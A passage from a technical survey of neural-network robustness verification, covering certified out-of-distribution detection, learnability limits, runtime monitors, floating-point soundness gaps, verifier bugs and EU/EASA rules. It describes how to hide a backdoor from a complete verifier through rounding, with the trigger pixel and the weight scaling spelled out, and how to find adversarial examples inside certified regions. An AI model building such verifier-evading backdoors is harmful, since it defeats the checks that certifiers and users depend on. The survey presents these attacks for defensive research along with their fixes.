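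GOOD's guarantees were nearly perfect when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training images. For a network that reads house numbers, it guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% against CIFAR-100 photographs altered by up to 0.03. For a network that reads digits, it guaranteed an AUROC of only 3.3% against letters altered by up to 0.3, although the AUROC on unaltered letters was 99.0%.

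On CIFAR-10, the outliers used in training included some images of CIFAR-10 classes, so requiring low confidence on all of them also lowered the network's confidence on ordinary images. Requiring it on only the easiest 80% of outliers gave a better compromise. The network classified 90.1% of ordinary images correctly, the same as without the extra training. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 85.6% without an attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 42.3%.

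GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds become too loose in deeper ones. ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore leaves the classifier alone and trains a second, small network to estimate the probability q(x) that an image is ordinary. The combined probability of class y is

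q(x) · p(y | x, in) + (1 − q(x))/K

Since p(y | x, in) is at most 1, the confidence is at most 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K. If a verifier proves that q stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, a ten-class system's confidence there stays below 28% whatever the main classifier outputs, so only the small network needs a proof.

ProoD also guarantees low confidence far from the training data by requiring all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The signals entering that layer come from ReLUs, so they are never negative. Along almost any ray, the signals eventually grow without limit, which drives the score down and q towards zero.

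The table gives ProoD's AUROC when an attacker can alter the anomalous images by up to 0.01. The animal classifier uses Restricted ImageNet.

| Ordinary images | Anomalous images | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Animals | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

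ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, almost the same as an ordinary network's 95.01%. Its guarantees are so close to its results under attack that a more precise verifier would hardly improve them. But several are barely better than guessing, and the one for CIFAR-100 is much worse.

The guarantees look weaker still at a fixed threshold, which a deployed detector needs. Franco and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed. The bounds for ProoD could not rule out an attacker getting every anomalous image accepted, and actual attacks succeeded with 86.5% of them. For GOOD, the bounds showed that an attacker could get at most 72.5% accepted.

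### A smoothing certificate with gaps

Franco and colleagues proposed a certificate based on randomised smoothing, which needs no special training. Averaging a network's output over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits how fast its confidence can change. If the averaged confidence p is above one half, then within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) it cannot rise above

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.6 this gives a limit of 0.80. Once p exceeds about 0.66, the limit is above 1 and is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1.

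If p is at most one half, as it should be for an anomalous image, the method provides no certificate. Franco and colleagues gave such images a score of zero, which counts them as clearly anomalous. Their "guaranteed" L2 AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not equivalent to the guarantees for GOOD and ProoD. They say that the limit on the rate of change does not hold for these images, but their proof of it does not depend on p. A certificate with a fixed radius could cover these images. With σ = 0.5, for example, a change of L2 length 0.1 could raise the averaged confidence by at most 0.16.

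The full system, DISTRO, adds a denoiser to ProoD. This raised the AUROC under L∞ attacks of size 0.01 from 64.2% to 83.2%, while the guaranteed L∞ figure stayed at about 59.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the denoiser's randomness, which makes standard attacks less effective. The results reported for ATOM, a retrained detector, are impossible because its AUROC under attack (62.8%) is lower than its guaranteed AUROC (97.6%), and a valid guarantee is a lower bound on AUROC under attack.

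### Which inputs remain uncovered

Each GOOD or ProoD certificate covers small changes to one anomalous image. The certificate cannot help if the network is already confident about that image, and nothing guarantees low confidence on a new kind of anomaly before someone runs the bound on it. CCU and ProoD guarantee low confidence on inputs very far from the training data, but many of those inputs are not valid images. Most of the anomalous images a car's camera might capture are neither close to a certified image nor that far from the training data, so no proof covers them in advance.

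These certificates also do not cover ordinary images that an attacker has altered. ProoD can be combined with a robust classifier to cover these, though robust classifiers are usually less accurate. Larger changes and other kinds of change, such as a sticker or a new camera angle, need separate proofs.

### What no amount of training can provide

Learning theory describes when a better training method could, in principle, close the gap. In the standard set-up, the learner sees only ordinary examples and must later separate them from anomalies drawn from an unknown source. If the ordinary and anomalous sources can produce the same image, no detector can be perfect. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that detection can be unlearnable even when the sources never overlap.

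Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result and disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures. They allowed the learner to use any rule and to take any finite number of samples before stopping. Detection was still impossible without further assumptions, because any finite sample fits too many explanations. If the ordinary examples are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the source might produce every number from 0 to 1, which would make 0.5 ordinary, or only those three, in which case 0.5 could be an anomaly.

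Anomaly detection is learnable if anomalies are always farther than some known distance τ from everything the ordinary source can produce. The learner can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an anomaly, and it rejects fewer ordinary inputs as it gets more examples. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs.

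The number of boxes needed to cover the input space can be enormous. With τ = 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1, ten intervals cover the range of one pixel value, but covering all combinations of 3,072 pixel values under L∞ takes 10³⁰⁷² boxes. Photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so this worst-case count is too high for them, but nobody knows the right τ for photographs.

Garov and Chaudhuri found that detection is also learnable if the sources don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, likewise argue that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The theorems therefore leave open whether detectors can work on real images, but they show that any guarantee requires an assumption about the anomalies that ordinary training images alone cannot confirm.

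### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A separate limit applies to altered versions of ordinary images. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. A robust detector must classify the original image correctly, and must either reject or correctly classify every altered version within ε.

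1. It receives an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses its label, which must be correct.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is one.
3. Whatever image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector accepted it, so the label is again correct.

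The search in step 2 is normally far too slow for a practical defence, but the procedure is a good test of whether a claim is plausible, because researchers know of no way to gain much robustness from unlimited computation on the same data. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best at the time had about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Later attacks had completely broken many of them.

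Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a robust detector for changes twice as large by rejecting every image that lacks a certificate, as an abstaining network does. The theorem assumes that every attack starts from an image with a correct label, so it does not cover images of unfamiliar animals or static.

### What a runtime monitor adds

A runtime monitor checks each input while the system is operating and hands control to a fallback if the input lies outside the region that a proof covers. If S is that region, the proof establishes that the output is acceptable for every input in S, so

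P(unacceptable output is used) ≤ P(input is outside S and the monitor accepts it)

For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, S is defined by a range for each of five numbers. Checking whether an input is in S takes ten comparisons, and the right-hand side is zero as long as the monitor works correctly.

The check is much harder for camera images. A monitor that accepted only photographs within the certified balls around test images would reject nearly every photograph. In the taxiing example, S consists of the images that the generator can produce for the aircraft's true position. To check whether an image is in S, the monitor would have to search through the generator's inputs, and it would also need to know the position from another source.

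A learned anomaly detector is fast enough but only approximates S, and its mistakes weaken the guarantee. Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames per second, one frame in 1,000 is anomalous, and the monitor performs like the best detector in the earlier table. It would reject an ordinary frame about once a second and accept an anomalous one about once every 18 minutes, and neither rate would hold under attack. Requiring several rejections in a row would remove many false alarms, but an unfamiliar object usually stays in view for many frames, and a detector that accepts it in one frame is likely to accept it in others.

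Some monitors can detect unfamiliar conditions without interpreting the camera image. A clock and a satellite position can show that an aircraft is taxiing at night or at an airport that the training images did not include, and altering the image affects neither. They cannot reveal a fallen tree on a familiar runway at noon, so they leave fewer anomalies for a learned detector to catch but do not replace it.

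## Does a proof about a network hold for the deployed system?

Verifiers usually prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round most results, so the network running in a product computes a slightly different function. The difference is normally tiny, but a proof has to hold for every input in a region, including those where it changes the label. A verified claim can also be false for the product because the verifier has a bug, or because the product changes the image or the network.

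### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits, so near 10²⁰ the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart. The result of a three-term sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

In the first line, 2020 is less than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, so adding it to 10²⁰ changes nothing.

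Neural networks mostly use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, and a single neuron may add thousands of products. Different chips and software libraries add them in different orders, so rounding can give the same network slightly different scores on different machines. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, the file format used in the verification competition, does not record such details.

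They also show that rounding can break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286.

### Adversarial examples inside proved regions

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for adversarial examples where a verifier had ruled them out. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on small adversarially trained networks.

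1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies, and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the margin is smallest.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that point. Keep those that lower the margin computed by the real program, until the label changes.

They tried this attack on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing a network's convolutions in the software library PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded on 8 of the 64 images with the most resistant method, and on 32 with a fast method that has larger rounding errors.

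These images were deliberately close to the limit of what the verifier could certify. Most certified images probably have a smallest margin far above the rounding error, so the result is not evidence that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, which computes looser bounds, certified 29 of the original 32 MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, such as ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, guarantees nothing unless somebody has bounded the rounding error. An attacker who designs the network can also make that error matter more. Jia and Rinard got CROWN to wrongly verify a network as robust by making the scores of two classes differ by only 0.0000001.

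### A backdoor that the verifier missed

A company might submit a network to an authority for certification and hide something in it. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built such a network around a neuron that computes

ω − ω + 1

with ω = 10¹⁷. The exact answer is 1, and the network gets it right because it adds the 1 last. The optimisation software inside MIPVerify can effectively add in another order, lose the 1 to rounding and conclude that the neuron always outputs 0.

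Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the backdoor moves every label up by one, so a "3" becomes a "4". That pixel is always 0 in MNIST, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 always can. The true error rate under attack was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

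A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can replace it with smaller weights that multiply across many layers. A total factor of 2⁵⁴ was usually enough to fool the verifier, and 20 layers can produce it with an average weight of only about 6.5.

The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%, and the two huge weights no longer cancelled exactly. The backdoor then either stopped working or became detectable by the verifier. In one altered network where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

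In one such attack, the verifier calculates exactly, but the product's chip adds the 1 before subtracting ω, so the switch has one value in the proof and another in the product. An attacker can therefore build a network that is robust in exact arithmetic and misbehaves only on certain hardware. Even a flawless verifier would approve this network, because the proof is about a different calculation from the one the chip performs.

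### Proofs that allow for rounding

A verifier can avoid this by adding the largest possible rounding error to its bounds. If a computer adds n numbers a₁ to aₙ in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one addition, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the 64-bit format. For the backdoor neuron, this gives about 44. A verifier using the formula could conclude only that the neuron's value lies between about −43 and 45, so it could not rule out the backdoor.

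This makes the bounds looser. For an ordinary neuron that adds 1,000 numbers of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the formula allows an error of 0.06. The actual error is usually much smaller because many rounding errors cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case, and the allowances build up from layer to layer. Some fast convolution methods also calculate different intermediate numbers and need their own formulas. Jia and Rinard therefore want developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors.

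Another option is to use a network that calculates with whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order as long as they fit in the available bits, so the verifier's arithmetic can match the deployed system's exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend this but note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks.

A developer could also verify the program code itself, as engineers do for other critical software. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer on 11%, a wrong one on 3% and no verdict on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet practical even for a small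 image classifier.

### Rounding in randomised smoothing

The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes exact Gaussian noise. Suppose a computer can only draw noise in steps of 0.01. The third decimal of a noisy pixel value is then always 0 if the pixel started at 0.500, and always 5 if it started at 0.505. A classifier that reads this digit can tell the two starting values apart, so a shift of 0.005 could change every vote, although the theorem implies that the votes change only gradually.

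Real floating-point noise leaves similar but subtler traces. In 2022, Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier for which the standard method certified a radius of 1.26, even though there was an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10.

Their repair relies on digital images having a limited set of pixel values. The software rounds all noisy values to one fixed grid and draws them with the probabilities that exact Gaussian noise would give after rounding. The theorem holds for any classifier, so the rounding can be treated as part of the classifier. The repaired method was about as fast as the original and gave matching certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested, so there is little reason not to use it.

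### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and a mistake in it can turn a correct method into false proofs. The verification competition's scores of +10 for a right answer and −150 for a wrong one discourage false claims. If a tool is right with probability p, answering pays on average only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above 93.75%. But the organisers normally discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

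Rounding complicates even that check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

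A false proof can earn full marks if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, but the claim later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got the top score. ACT's results may be correct, but it proved only 35 claims on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

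Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created problems whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. For each chosen point x*, the training penalised

max(0, score of the right class − score of the wrong class + 0.01)

which becomes zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would have made the point easier to find. Zhou and colleagues then ran AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the points that both missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that claims to have proved robustness around one of them has a bug.

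The benchmark exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers tested. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported that it had proved robustness in all nine cases with one way of splitting the problem and in six with another. NeuralSAT made the same mistake. Both tools relied on a shared library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its average. The library assumed that the blocks never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

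This is a serious problem for the usual practice of comparing tools, because two verifiers that share code can agree on a false proof. An older version of Marabou also failed on 19 of 20 hidden counterexamples in two vision transformers, and its developers suspect the way it used an outside solver. PyRAT made no false claims, though it did not support the transformers. Most of the other networks exposed no bugs in any tool, so the failures were concentrated in less common components.

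The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 claims and lost points on one answer. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples, proved 14 claims and lost no points. NeuralSAT lost points on eight answers.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. If a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, users normally have to trust it, unless it also outputs a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

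The verifier split the toy network's square of inputs into three parts. A proof would list these parts, along with the straight lines and multipliers used to compute each part's bound. The checker would confirm that the parts cover the whole square, that the lines are valid, and that the arithmetic gives a positive number. It would not need to check how the verifier chose the splits or the multipliers, which is what most of the complicated code does. But a search with a million parts would produce a very long proof.

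Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a long-term goal.

The checker can have bugs too, so some researchers write it in a proof assistant, a system whose small core program checks every step of a mathematical argument. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in the proof assistant Lean. A developer defines a network in Lean, and the system uses the same definition to run the network and to check claims about it. It can also accept a certificate from an outside verifier after checking it against that definition. Earlier work did something similar in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

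This is the best available answer to bugs in verifiers, and it also reduces the risk that the verifier and the developer use different versions of the network. It does not by itself remove the rounding problem, because the definition in Lean still has to describe the arithmetic of the deployed chip.

### From the network to the product

A camera image usually passes through other software before it reaches the network. Suppose this software divides every pixel value by 0.25, a typical way of rescaling inputs. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 in the rescaled values then covers changes of only up to 2/255 in the image itself. Resizing by averaging neighbouring pixels keeps a change of at most ε within ε, but some sharper resizing methods use negative weights and can enlarge it. The simplest solution is to include these steps in the network that the verifier checks.

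Developers often compress a network before installing it, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which changes the function it computes. The toy network's lead was 2.5 minus two ReLU terms, with a minimum of 0.5. If a crude format stored 2.5 as 2, the minimum would fall to 0 and the prediction would no longer be robust.

A developer can verify the compressed network directly, or prove that compression changes the lead by less than the minimum lead established in the original proof. In the toy case, any change smaller than 0.5 across the whole region would be safe. The competition adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a format for stating claims, in 2026. With it, users can describe several networks in one claim, which makes such comparisons easier to specify.

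Updates cause the same difficulty, because a proof applies to one exact set of weights and retraining changes them. Le and Cao trained networks with different random seeds and got nearly the same accuracy but very different certified accuracy, so a developer cannot assume that an updated network is as robust as the old one. Comparing digital fingerprints of the installed and verified files would at least catch an accidental mismatch.

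Even a verified network is only one component of the deployed system. A car may combine the network's output with a map, other sensors and its memory of earlier signs, so it can still take the wrong action when the label is correct.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must address attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate, but the article does not require a mathematical proof or specify a perturbation set. It lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Developers also have to document their test procedures, robustness measurements and security measures.

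The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers can find the date in force in the amended text. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

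The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Formal methods are mathematical techniques such as those used in verifiers. The standard is voluntary, so it does not oblige developers to produce a proof. A companion report also covers statistical and empirical tests.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing the gap between model and product. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the trained model is stable and robust in them. They must then check the model in the form that will run on the aircraft, and show that it has kept its verified properties through conversion and optimisation. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence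 alongside testing, and does not require a robustness proof in every case. For an image network too large for current verifiers, a developer would have to rely mostly on tests, including tests on the actual hardware.
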